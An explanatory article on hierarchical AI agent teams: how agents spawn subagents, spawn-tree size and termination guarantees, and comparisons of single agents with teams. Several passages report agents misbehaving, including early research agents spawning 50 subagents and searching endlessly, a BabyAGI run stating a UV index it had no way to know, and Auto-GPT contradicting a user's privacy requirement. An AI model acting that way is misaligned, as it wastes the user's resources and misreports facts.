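# Hierarchical teams of AI agents: how agents start subagents, and what makes the process stop

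## How AI agents start other agents, and what it takes for the process to end

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. On each pass, the model reads the text so far, requests an action such as a web search or a file edit, and receives the result. The loop repeats until the model stops or something stops it. Software called the harness runs the loop, carries out the actions (the model's "tools"), adds the results to the text, and enforces any limits the developer has set. Many harnesses include a tool that starts another agent. An agent with this tool can split a task, assign the parts to new agents, wait for their reports, and combine them. If the new agents also have the tool, they can do the same with their own parts, creating a hierarchy that nobody planned in advance. Its size depends on the models' choices during the run, and nothing in the basic design forces the run to end.

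Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that average about three-quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once. A model keeps nothing from one pass to the next, so the harness has to send the record of the run so far each time, and that record has to fit in the window.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone asks an agent to compare house prices, hospitals and trains in Leeds, York and Sheffield, and to recommend one city for two retired parents to live in. The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A single agent might read 45 web pages of 4,000 tokens each, one after another, and then write its answer with all 180,000 tokens in its context.

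Alternatively, the agent starts three subagents, one per town, and writes each a short brief. Each subagent starts with only its brief in its context, reads fifteen pages and returns a report of about 500 tokens. The agent that split the task is the boss agent (also called the orchestrator, lead agent, supervisor or parent). It reads the 1,500 tokens of reports, weighs them and writes the recommendation.

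An agent spawns a subagent when it starts one during a run. Suppose the Sheffield subagent finds the hospital question unexpectedly complicated and spawns two subagents, one for hospitals and one for everything else. The run now has six agents, which form a spawn tree. The boss agent is the root, at depth 0, the three town agents are at depth 1, and Sheffield's two subagents are at depth 2. An agent's fan-out is the total number of subagents it starts. Here the root has a fan-out of three, Sheffield has two, and the other agents have zero.

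Developers split work like this for two reasons. One is speed. If each town takes five minutes, three subagents working at the same time finish in five minutes and a single agent needs fifteen. The other is to keep each context small. Weng (2023), in an early survey of agents built on language models, put finite context length first among their limitations, since past history, instructions and tool results all have to share the same space. Small contexts also save rereading. If the single agent reads one page per pass and the harness resends everything each time, the model takes in 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 45) tokens of web pages, or about 4.1 million. Three subagents with fifteen pages each take in about 1.4 million between them. (Model providers often discount text that the model has recently processed, so the gap in money is narrower.)

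But coordinating subagents takes tokens and time and introduces errors, because the boss agent has to split the task, give instructions, wait for the reports and merge them. For example, the York subagent might report prices for flats while the other two report prices for houses. A single agent would probably have noticed the mismatch. The boss agent sees only three short reports, and it must either have the York subagent redo its search or recommend a town using figures that aren't comparable.

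### Auto-GPT and BabyAGI

Two hobby projects from the spring of 2023 showed the difficulty of getting agents to stop. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the games and software company Significant Gravitas, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, according to IBM's *What is AutoGPT?*. The program ran OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in a loop. Weng reproduced its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives on every pass. The prompt lists twenty commands, including "start_agent", which takes a name, a task and a prompt and starts another agent. Other commands message, list or delete these agents, and the last, "task_complete", shuts the program down.

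Auto-GPT could already start other agents, and the model chose when to declare the task complete. The prompt includes a reminder that every command has a cost and a request to be economical, but this is only a written request. By default, the real limit was human approval, which the program asked for before each step. Continuous mode removed that check, and AutoGPT's user guide includes a warning that the mode "may cause your AI to run forever". An optional setting caps the number of passes.

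The blogger Zvi, in *On AutoGPT*, compared the program's subtasks to recursive function calls, where a function calls itself on ever smaller pieces until one is small enough to handle directly. A programmer who writes a recursive function makes sure that the input shrinks. For example, a function can sort a hundred names by sorting two lists of fifty, and so on down to lists of one, which need no sorting. But Auto-GPT's subtasks were English sentences, and nothing in the commands or the prompt required a subtask to be smaller than the task it came from.

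BabyAGI is simpler, and one can follow it completely. Its author, Yohei Nakajima, is primarily an investor and not a software developer, and a friend supplied the name, as Fortune (2023) reported. The version that Nakajima put on GitHub had 105 lines of code. Strictly speaking it spawns no agents. One program sends three different prompts to a model and keeps a to-do list. But tasks on the list give rise to more tasks much as agents give rise to more agents, and the same counting applies to both. *BabyAGI源码解读(2)*, a Chinese-language walkthrough that reprints the core of the program, gives the loop as follows:

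1. Take the first task off the list.
2. Send it to the model, together with the overall objective and up to five relevant results from earlier tasks, and store the answer.
3. Show the model that answer and the tasks still waiting, and ask for any new tasks that the objective requires. Add them to the list.
4. Ask the model to sort the list by priority. The prompt includes the line "Do not remove any tasks."
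5. Pause for five seconds and return to step 1.

The program exits only if the list is empty at step 1, when it prints "Done." For the list to empty, the model has to return no new tasks at step 3 often enough. If the list holds L tasks and the model adds k on a pass, the list then holds L − 1 + k. A run that starts with one task can therefore end after n passes only if the model has added exactly n − 1 tasks in total, which is fewer than one per pass on average. This condition is hard to meet because the model must consider, after every task, what else the objective might need.

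A tester at Tom's Hardware asked BabyAGI for five how-to articles about Windows 11. It wrote the first article on its list, then replaced the list and started again from the top, sometimes with a topic it had already covered. The run ended when the tester pressed CTRL+C. With Auto-GPT, the same tester listed "stop" among the goals as a precaution.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building applications on language models, published its own version of BabyAGI with a cap on the number of passes through the loop. A comment beside that setting in LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* reads "If None, will keep on going forever". In LangChain's Python source code, the loop ends only when it reaches the cap, so without one the program would keep looping even after the task list was empty.

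### How large a spawn tree gets

Take the tidy case first. Every agent above depth D starts b subagents, and the agents at depth D start none. The layers then hold 1, b, b² and so on up to b^D agents, and the total is

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^D = (b^(D+1) − 1) / (b − 1).

To check the formula, multiply the sum by b and subtract the original sum. Everything cancels except b^(D+1) − 1.

| Fan-out | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
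|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 781 | 3,906 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 11,111 | 111,111 |

Even a modest fan-out of five gives a total of 156 agents at depth 3 and 3,906 at depth 5. Because 3,125 of those 3,906 are in the bottom layer, a nesting limit, which is a rule in the harness that forbids spawning below a set depth, has a strong effect. Cutting the depth from 5 to 3 removes 96% of the agents, while cutting the fan-out from five to four at depth 5 still leaves 1,365. A concurrency cap, which limits how many subagents run at once, does not change the total. With a cap of ten, all 3,906 agents still run, in about 391 batches.

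Real spawn trees are ragged. Many agents start no subagents and a few start a lot. The standard mathematical model for this is the branching process, which Francis Galton and Henry William Watson studied in the 1870s to find out how surnames die out. In the version for agents, each agent starts a random number of subagents, m on average, independently of all the others. Layer n then holds m^n agents on average. If m is below 1, the expected total is

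1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m),

which is 2 agents at m = 0.5, 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99.

The size of individual runs varies widely around these averages. Suppose m = 0.9 and the number of subagents each agent starts follows a Poisson distribution, a common choice for random counts. In about 41% of runs the root starts no subagents, and more than half of all runs have at most two agents. Yet the standard deviation of the total number of agents is 30, three times the mean, and between 1% and 2% of runs grow past 100 agents.

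When m is above 1, some runs never end. A run ends exactly when every branch started by the root's subagents ends, so for Poisson counts the probability q that a run ends satisfies q = e^(m(q − 1)). At m = 1.2 the relevant solution is q ≈ 0.69, so about 31% of runs go on forever. The other 69% are small, with fewer than six agents on average. The danger is therefore easy to miss in testing, because five trial runs would all end quickly about 15% of the time. At m = 1, a run ends with probability 1 (unless every agent starts exactly one subagent, in which case it never ends), but the expected number of agents is infinite.

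The simple model assumes that agents choose independently and with the same odds, and real agents do neither. Subtasks ought to get smaller further down the tree, so deeper agents should start fewer subagents, which helps the run end. But the agents in a run usually use the same AI model, and they can also share a misunderstanding. If the root's brief makes a small job sound enormous, every subagent starts from that brief. Suppose half of all requests lead to m = 0.5 and the other half, because of how users word them, to m = 1.3. A developer who put the average, 0.9, into the simple model would wrongly conclude that every run ends. About 42% of the runs with m = 1.3 never end, which is 21% of all runs.

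BabyAGI breaks the assumption in another way. Its prompt includes the waiting tasks and an instruction not to create new ones that overlap with them, so a long list should discourage additions. In one run on LangChain's documentation page *BabyAGI*, the list held 8 tasks after the first pass, then 12, 12, 12, 11, 10, 9, 8 and 6. The run seems to be heading towards an end, but several of the lists break off mid-sentence, so a limit on the length of the model's output may have cut some tasks. The branching process is more useful for explaining why small changes near m = 1 matter so much than for predicting how any particular system will behave.

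### When a run has to end

A termination guarantee is an argument that every run must end, whatever the models in it decide. This is stronger than showing that a run ends with probability 1. A spawn tree is guaranteed to end if its depth is bounded, each agent starts finitely many subagents, and each agent halts once its subagents have reported or failed. The first two conditions give the tree finitely many layers, with finitely many agents in each. Agents in the deepest layer have no subagents to wait for, so they halt. The agents in the layer above can then halt, and so on up to the root.

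König's lemma, which Dénes Kőnig published in 1927, is that an infinite tree in which every node has finitely many children must contain an infinitely long path. So if every agent starts finitely many subagents and every chain of delegation stops somewhere, the whole tree is finite. This condition is a little weaker than a fixed depth, because it can hold even if nobody can say beforehand how deep the tree will go.

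Without these conditions, it is easy to build a run that never ends. If depth has no limit, each agent can pass its whole task to a new subagent forever. Even with nesting limited to one layer, a root agent that never halts can keep starting subagents. An agent that never starts any subagents can also retry the same failing search indefinitely. A finite run can still cost too much, because König's lemma gives no upper limit on the size of the tree. If both fan-out and depth have numerical caps, the formula above gives that limit.

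The requirement that every agent halts is hard to check before starting an agent. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a computer program will halt. Suppose a program H could do this for every program. Then someone could write a program P that runs H on P itself and does the opposite. If H outputs "halts", P loops forever, and if H outputs "loops", P halts. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. The same limit applies to agents because they can run code. The task "run this program and report when it finishes" ends only if the program does. Many individual cases can still be decided, such as a program that counts to ten and then stops.

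A harness doesn't need such a test, because it can count passes and switch any agent off after, say, 1,000. The run then halts, whatever the agent would have done on pass 1,001. The counter must be in the harness, where the model can't change it, and it must cover the whole spawn tree, because a limit per agent doesn't bound the total if agents can freely start new ones. The harness also needs a time limit in case a tool call hangs and the next pass never starts. Auto-GPT's prompt left this to the model too, telling it to use subprocesses for commands "that will not terminate within a few minutes". The model therefore had to predict whether a command would finish in time without running it, a task much like the halting problem.

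Developers and researchers have used three methods to guarantee that the process ends. The simplest is to cap depth, fan-out and passes; coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have nesting limits of this sort. The second is a budget of tokens or money shared by every agent in the spawn tree. Every model call uses some of it, so a finite budget allows only finitely many calls. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) catalogued 63 cases of overspending and then built a mechanism to enforce such a budget. The third is a measure of task size that shrinks with each delegation, which Auto-GPT's recursion lacked. Every task gets a whole-number size, and the harness refuses any delegation in which the subtask is not smaller than the task. Sizes cannot fall below zero, so every chain of delegation ends, and if each agent starts only finitely many subagents, König's lemma implies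 that the whole tree is finite. Each agent must still halt on its own work, and it is hard to assign sizes to tasks that people and models describe in ordinary English.

### Ending and succeeding

None of these ways of stopping guarantees a good answer. Computer scientists distinguish partial correctness, which means that if a program ends then its output is right, from total correctness, which means that it does end and its output is right. A forced stop guarantees only that the program ends. An agent that stops on its own may also produce the wrong output. The Auto-GPT run in which the Tom's Hardware tester listed "stop" as a goal finished after about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, with three web pages for an invented design company. The tester had specified that the company collects no user data, but according to the privacy page it might collect several types of personal information.

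The process can stop too late or too early. In runaway spawning, agents keep starting subagents far beyond what the task needs. Premature termination happens when an agent stops, or the harness stops it, before its task is done. LangChain's page has a small example of each, with to-do items in place of subagents. The objective in both was a weather report for San Francisco.

In one run, the model had no tools and was capped at three passes. The first pass produced a list of eleven tasks, including a forecast for the next three months, with writing the report last. After the second pass, the list again had eleven tasks, and the report was still last. In the third pass, the model gave the current UV index as 5, although it had no way to look it up. The cap then ended the run. In the LangChain user guide's version of the same run, the program's final output is the objective it started with.

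The other run had a search tool and a cap of ten passes. Its first task was to make a to-do list, but it returned what was in effect the finished product: sunny, 70 degrees Fahrenheit, light winds, low humidity. No step in BabyAGI's loop checks whether a result meets the objective, so the program added eight tasks and ran nine more passes. Two of them researched the average wind speed over the past month and got different figures, 3.2 and 2.7 metres per second. A cap of one pass would have been ideal for this run, but it would have stopped the other run when it had only drawn up its list.

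## Anthropic's research system: one boss and one layer of subagents

A developer can let the model decide how much work to do on each question instead of fixing a cap on passes. Anthropic did this in Claude's Research feature, which searches the web and a user's own documents and writes a report with citations. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent (the boss) that starts subagents to search in parallel. In the described workflow, only the lead agent starts subagents, so the spawn tree has one layer below the root.

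### One query from plan to citations

Suppose a user asks how the semiconductor shortage began and whether it is over. In Anthropic's system, the lead agent first assesses how complex the question is, which tools suit it and how many subagents it needs. It then saves its plan to a memory outside its context, because the system truncates the context beyond 200,000 tokens and could cut the plan.

Next, the lead agent writes a message to each subagent, usually starting three to five at once. One might research the 2021 car chip shortage and another chip supply in 2025. Each subagent searches on its own, often making three or more tool calls at a time. It checks the quality of each batch of results, looks for gaps and chooses its next query. Finally, it condenses its findings into a report for the lead agent.

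The lead agent combines the reports and decides whether to start another round. If two subagents give different dates for the end of the shortage, for instance, it can send a new one to resolve the conflict. Once it judges that it has enough information, it writes the answer itself. Anthropic's published example prompts from the system, as quoted in notes at jc-aiwiki.pages.dev, forbid it from creating a subagent to write the final report. The lead agent leaves out citations. A separate agent, the CitationAgent, uses the report and the source documents to find where each citation belongs.

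The lead agent waits for every subagent in a round to finish before it continues. This keeps coordination simple, but one slow search can hold up the whole run. The lead agent can't redirect a subagent in the middle of a search, and subagents can't coordinate with one another. If the subagent working on 2025 finds information that changes the account of 2021, the subagent working on 2021 continues without it.

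Anthropic reports that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. The baseline was its earlier system, which ran subagents and tool calls one after another, so the figure doesn't measure the speedup over a single agent.

### What goes into a delegation message

Anthropic says each message to a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Lecture slides from UT Austin call this a "four-field contract" and include a budget among the boundaries.

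At first, Anthropic let the lead agent write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Each subagent had to guess which part of the broad topic to cover, without seeing what the others had chosen. In one run, a subagent explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The duplicate work wasted tokens, and nothing ensured that any subagent had covered the years in between.

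A better message to the first subagent might read:

- Goal: explain what caused the shortage of car chips in 2021 and when supply recovered.
- Output: up to ten dated findings, each with its source, in under 500 words.
- Tools: web search, with company filings and trade statistics preferred to news summaries.
- Boundaries: cars only, and nothing after 2022. Other subagents cover later years and consumer electronics. Stop after 15 tool calls.

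The boundaries prevent duplication, but the lead agent still has to check that the tasks together cover the whole question. If the next message starts in 2024, no subagent covers 2023. In the earlier example of three towns, an output format that specified "the median price of a three-bedroom house" would have prevented the mismatch between flats and houses.

Setting these boundaries is hard because the lead agent has to do it before any agent has read much. Simon Willison, a programmer whom Anthropic's account had won over to multi-agent systems, quotes part of the lead agent's prompt in a short post, *Anthropic* (2025). The quoted part includes an instruction for the lead agent to do any quick initial investigation itself before starting several subagents in parallel.

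### More agents or more tokens?

Anthropic compared a single Claude Opus 4 agent with a team in which Opus 4 was the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 ran the subagents. The team did 90.2% better on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. This is presumably a relative gain, but Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores, so it could be a rise from 0.40 to 0.76 or from 0.10 to 0.19.

One question was who sits on the boards of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team split up the job and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed. The question suits a team very well because there are dozens of companies, each board can be looked up without knowing the others, and merging the results only means joining lists. Anthropic says the system does especially well on such questions, which it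 calls breadth-first.

The team also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. That ratio is rough, because people may give a research team harder questions. Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, says a team uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent for equivalent tasks.

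Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, a public test of how well agents find obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the share to 95%. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens". The 80% and the 90.2% come from different tests, so they don't show that tokens account for 80% of the team's advantage.

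One argument for the hierarchy itself is that a single agent can't easily use the extra tokens well. Five agents with context windows of 200,000 tokens each have room for a million tokens between them, and no subagent has to read pages that only another one needs. But a single agent can also summarise its work, clear its context and carry on, and Anthropic notes that such methods now let one agent work for much longer. Anthropic also found in 2025 that moving to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the token budget of the older Sonnet 3.7 did.

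The internal evaluation can't settle the question, because Anthropic reports no run in which the single agent had the team's budget. Later experiments by other researchers did equalise the budgets. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team instead compared different prompts for swarms of agents that had 12 hours to build a game. Some swarms had a prompt that made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. Anthropic found that this made little difference compared with telling the agents to form teams. But the games were bad under every prompt, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit that would appear on a task the agents could do.

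### Fifty subagents for a simple query

Early versions of the research system had trouble stopping. Agents started 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, and distracted each other with updates. When Anthropic's engineers watched simulated runs step by step, they also saw agents keep working after they had enough results. The system started too many subagents even though it had only one layer of them. If each of 50 subagents makes ten tool calls, the run makes 500 calls to find a fact that one agent could have found with a few.

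The engineers responded by writing rules about effort into the prompt:

| Type of question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 agent | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 subagents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents | No figure given |

Subagents should therefore make 20 to 60 calls in total for a comparison. Anthropic reports that the rules help the lead agent avoid putting too much effort into simple queries, but gives no before-and-after rates.

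These rules are advice that the model can fail to follow, unlike a limit enforced by a counter in the harness. The lead agent must decide which row of the table applies, and if it mistakes a simple question for complex research, following the rules means starting more than ten subagents. The last row has no upper limit. Anthropic also mentions "explicit guardrails" to keep agents from spiralling out of control, but doesn't say whether they are instructions or limits in code.

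Having a single layer of subagents doesn't guarantee that the process stops either. As Anthropic describes the workflow, research ends when the lead agent decides it has enough information. Auto-GPT similarly let the model decide when to stop.

### Cognition's objection

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published "Don't Build Multi-Agents" in June 2025. Anthropic's account of its research system came out the next day, according to ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026). Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, argued that splitting a task among agents breaks up the knowledge each of them needs. According to *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, Yan's first principle is to share the full record of an agent's work, not just individual messages. His second is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results.

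Yan's example was a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between pipes. The subagent building the background misunderstands and makes scenery that belongs in Super Mario Bros., while the subagent building the bird makes one that moves nothing like the original. Giving both subagents the full request also fails, "in a quieter way", as harryfloyd points out when retelling the example in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*. Both subagents then know which game they are building, but neither can see the other's work, so the bird and the background come out in different visual styles.

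Clearer messages would not fully solve this problem. A lead agent can specify the colours and the size of the bird, but a program involves hundreds of small choices, and many of them only come up once someone is writing the code. Yan recommended using a single agent that does the work in sequence, with every earlier decision in its context. This is slower than working in parallel, and long tasks eventually fill the context window.

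LangChain replied that the two companies' posts had more in common than their titles suggested. According to Plushcap's summary of the reply, LangChain mainly distinguished between reading and writing. Subagents can read the same web page without affecting each other, but they can easily break each other's work when they edit the same program. Anthropic's system fits this distinction because its subagents read in parallel and one agent writes the report. Anthropic had also acknowledged that most coding tasks offer less parallel work than research does, and that multi-agent systems were poorly suited to tasks where all the agents need the same context.

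Reading involves implicit decisions too. A subagent has to decide what counts as the end of a shortage, or whether "house prices" includes flats. When subagents decide differently, the conflict is usually easier to repair, because the lead agent can ignore a report or send a subagent back to check. But it can do this only if the subagent's report includes the definition it used.

### What Cognition built next

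On 22 April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it had added some multi-agent workflows to Devin. Yan wrote on the company blog that "a narrower class works". In these workflows, one agent makes the changes and the others advise it, so "writes stay single-threaded", as Cognition put it.

The most successful example is a second agent that reviews Devin's code changes without seeing how Devin arrived at them. According to ZenML, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program), and about 58% of them are severe. This seems to conflict with Yan's first principle, since the reviewer deliberately works without the shared record. Cognition argues that models make worse decisions as their context grows, and that a reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions is free to question them. The bug count alone doesn't prove this, because a reviewer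 with the full history might find just as many.

Devin then uses its fuller knowledge of the task to decide which of the reviewer's findings to act on. Without that filter, the two agents could loop indefinitely, with the reviewer raising new points and Devin making changes nobody asked for.

Cognition also built a hierarchy. A manager Devin splits a large job, such as a feature that takes ten pull requests, and starts child Devins to do the parts. According to a Cognition product announcement, the manager can send corrections to a child while it works and read its full history. Anthropic's lead agent of 2025 could not redirect its subagents while they worked. The child Devins write code in parallel, so "single-threaded" seems to apply to each piece of the job, not the whole. The manager has to find pieces that are independent enough to be done in parallel.

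Yan's original problem remains unsolved. According to ZenML, one of Cognition's open questions is how a child agent can pass on a discovery that should change what its siblings are doing. Cognition expects better-trained models to help. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) likewise predicted that systems built mainly on clever prompts would not last.

### Subagents that code calls

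The benefits of subagents can be harder to find outside the companies that sell agents. Will Larson, who built an agent for internal use at a company, writes in *Building an internal agent* that he often thought he needed subagents and then "always found an alternative that felt more natural". He added them anyway, partly because the problem interested him. They worked fairly well, but he didn't find them particularly important to the company's workflows.

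In an addendum, Larson calls subagents "extremely useful" after all. The company had introduced workflows in which ordinary code runs the process, calls a subagent for one judgement, and then takes back control. The programmer, not a model, decides when a subagent starts and what happens after it reports. This is one company's experience, without measurements, but it suggests that subagents can be worth having even where a model-run hierarchy isn't.

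Larson's harness also gives each type of agent a list of the subagents it may start. If no chain of these permissions leads back to a type already in the chain, the spawn tree must have fewer layers below the root than there are types of agent, so spawning stops at a limited depth even if nobody sets a maximum.

### Anthropic's advice in 2026

Anthropic got its 2025 results with Claude 4 models, and its advice has since become more cautious. It now recommends starting with a single agent, because it has seen teams spend months building elaborate multi-agent systems and then find that a better prompt for one agent worked equally well. It recommends several agents in three situations: when irrelevant material fills the context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, and when an agent has so many tools that it struggles to choose among them.

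The guide also presents parallel work mainly as a way to be thorough. Multi-agent systems often take longer than a single agent because they do much more computation. This doesn't contradict the 90% time saving from 2025, which came from running an existing team in parallel.

Anthropic has moved close to Yan's position on how to divide work. It advises splitting a task only when the parts need different context, so the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests. In one experiment, Anthropic gave separate agents the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, and they used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

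Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* turns this into rules of thumb for programmers. Subagents suit tasks that involve exploring ten or more files, or at least three independent pieces of work. Small jobs, edits to the same file and steps that depend on one another should usually stay with one agent. Yet the guide also recommends a pipeline in which separate subagents design, implement and test a feature, which is close to the arrangement that did badly in Anthropic's experiment. This pipeline can work only if the written design includes everything the next agent needs. Anthropic also suggests giving simple jobs to subagents that run on cheaper models, which can save money.

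The guide includes an example of a stopping rule in code. When the agent tries to finish, a script runs the project's tests, and if any fail, the harness sends the agent back to work with the reason. This could keep an agent working forever on a test it cannot pass, so the script checks whether it has already sent the agent back. If it has, it lets the agent stop, even if the tests still fail.

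## Controlled comparisons of single agents and agent teams

Anthropic's evaluation couldn't separate the value of a hierarchy from the value of extra tokens. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two by giving single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and computing budget. They compared five arrangements:

- Single: one agent does everything.
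- Centralised: a boss agent directs three subagents and can run further rounds.
- Independent: three agents work without contact, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds and agree on an answer.
- Hybrid: a boss agent directs subagents that can also message one another.

The latest version of the study covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, and six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Testing nine models in five arrangements on four of the benchmarks gives 180 configurations. The other two benchmarks add 80 rather than 90, because Anthropic had withdrawn one of the models by the time they were run. Google's summary by Kim and Liu (2026), *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, describes the earlier version with 180 configurations, so its figures can differ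 from those below.

The researchers meant to give the single agent and the team equal computing budgets by allowing the single agent more passes through its loop than each team member. But the limits they list don't fit this plan. The single agent could make 10 passes, while three subagents making three passes each per round, for up to five rounds, could make 45, not counting the boss agent's.

### Gains on financial analysis, losses in Minecraft

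The table gives the single agent's average score on each benchmark and the relative change when a team did the work.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Boss agent with subagents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
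| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

Financial questions are easy to divide among agents. A single agent searched for merger news and then company filings, but didn't research them in enough depth. In a team with a boss agent, one subagent covered news and regulation, another covered filings, and a third covered the effects on the company's operations. The average score rose to 63.1%. Independent agents with no boss achieved most of the same gain, so much of it came from working in parallel.

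In PlanCraft, each action changes the state that the next one starts from. A single agent could make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks onto the crafting grid and crafting. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary because the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory. All four kinds of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

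Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to lower the score once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible, because a strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix. But on the three benchmarks where the single agent scored below 45%, a boss agent changed the score by +80.8%, +0.2% and −19.2%, so a low starting score isn't enough to make a team worthwhile. The statistical evidence is also weak, because the regression term for this effect loses significance once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks. The term that remains significant shows only that tasks which are easy for one agent are also easy for teams.

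### What a boss agent does to errors

A boss agent can catch some of the mistakes in its subagents' reports. Single agents left out facts they had already established at rates of 15.8% to 25.2%, depending on the configuration. The rate was 8.3% with a boss agent and 24.1% with independent agents. Contradictions also fell with a boss agent, from 12.3–18.7% to 9.1%. The boss agent introduced misunderstandings between agents, but at a rate of only 1.8%, compared with 12.4% in the hybrid arrangement, where subagents could also message one another.

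The study's "error amplification" scores are estimates, based on the tokens in each run's record, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. A single agent scores 1, a boss agent with subagents 4.4, and independent agents 17.2. These scores don't measure how often agents give wrong answers, and failure rates differed much less. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks on average, 1.18 times the 53% for single agents, and boss-led teams failed 54%. In the study's regression, error amplification had almost no effect of its own on performance.

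Even the advantage over independent agents may be due more to how the comparison was set up than to the boss agents. The independent agents' answers went into one document without a vote or any check for disagreement. A simple majority vote might have caught some of the same errors, but the study didn't include one.

### Predicting the best arrangement

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's score from the model's general ability, the numbers of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination. It explains about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler version that uses only ability and the numbers of tools and agents explains 36%, so the coordination measures add little.

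The equation does better at ranking arrangements. It correctly identified the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model that used only ability. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks. When the researchers tried three newer models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash) on BrowseComp-Plus, the equation wrongly ranked the hybrid arrangement first for all three. It predicted a score of 56%, but the hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%. A developer with a new model would still have to test the alternatives.

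### When splitting a 60-minute task pays

Teams took more turns than single agents, which needed 7.2 on average. Independent teams needed 11.4, debating teams 26.1, boss-led teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. The study reports the extra turns as overhead, a percentage of the single agent's turns, which is 285% for boss-led teams. Boss-led teams and single agents succeeded about equally often overall, but single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens. That implies the boss-led teams used about three times as many tokens, although the study describes the token budgets as equal. Some of the gain on financial analysis may therefore have come from extra tokens. The losses in PlanCraft are harder to attribute to unequal token use, because the teams did worse despite the extra work.

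Overhead can cancel the time that a team saves. Suppose a task takes one agent 60 minutes, and 80% of it can run in parallel. The boss agent does the 12 minutes of work that can't be split, and eight subagents share the other 48 minutes and finish in 6. Before overhead, the run takes 18 minutes and saves 42. If briefing the subagents and merging their reports takes 42 minutes, the team is no faster than the single agent. That is 5.25 minutes per subagent if the boss agent deals with them one at a time.

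If each of n subagents adds h minutes of briefing and merging, the task takes 12 + 48/n + hn minutes. Without this overhead (h = 0), the formula is Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl described in 1967, and no number of subagents can bring the time below 12 minutes.

| Subagents | No overhead | 1 minute each | 3 minutes each | 5.25 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 min | 38 min | 42 min | 46.5 min |
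| 4 | 24 min | 28 min | 36 min | 45 min |
| 8 | 18 min | 26 min | 42 min | 60 min |
| 16 | 15 min | 31 min | 63 min | 99 min |

If each subagent adds 5.25 minutes of overhead, using eight saves no time, but using four still saves 15 minutes. The best number of subagents is near √(48/h), where h is the overhead per subagent in minutes. That is about seven subagents at one minute each and four at three minutes each. The formula assumes that the work is divided equally. If one of eight subagents takes 12 minutes to do its part instead of 6, the whole run takes 6 minutes longer.

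The total number of tokens rises even when the run gets faster. If an agent uses 10,000 tokens per minute of work, the single agent uses 600,000. The team still has 60 minutes of work to do, plus 8 minutes of briefing and merging at one minute per subagent, which adds 80,000 tokens. If each subagent also reads 15,000 tokens of background, that adds another 120,000. The team then uses 800,000 tokens, a third more, and finishes in 26 minutes. At 5.25 minutes each, it uses 1.14 million tokens and saves no time. (The subagents' smaller contexts can recover some of this.)

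*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports token use by agent teams in application development. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as the team grew, so smaller teams used fewer tokens overall.

### Splitting a task at its bridges

The example assumes a figure of 80%, which is hard to know in advance. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find where a task can split. It represents a run as a graph in which each step is a point. A line joins two steps if removing the earlier one from the agent's history would make the later action noticeably worse. The proposed rule is to start subagents only at bridge edges, which are lines whose removal would cut the graph into two separate parts.

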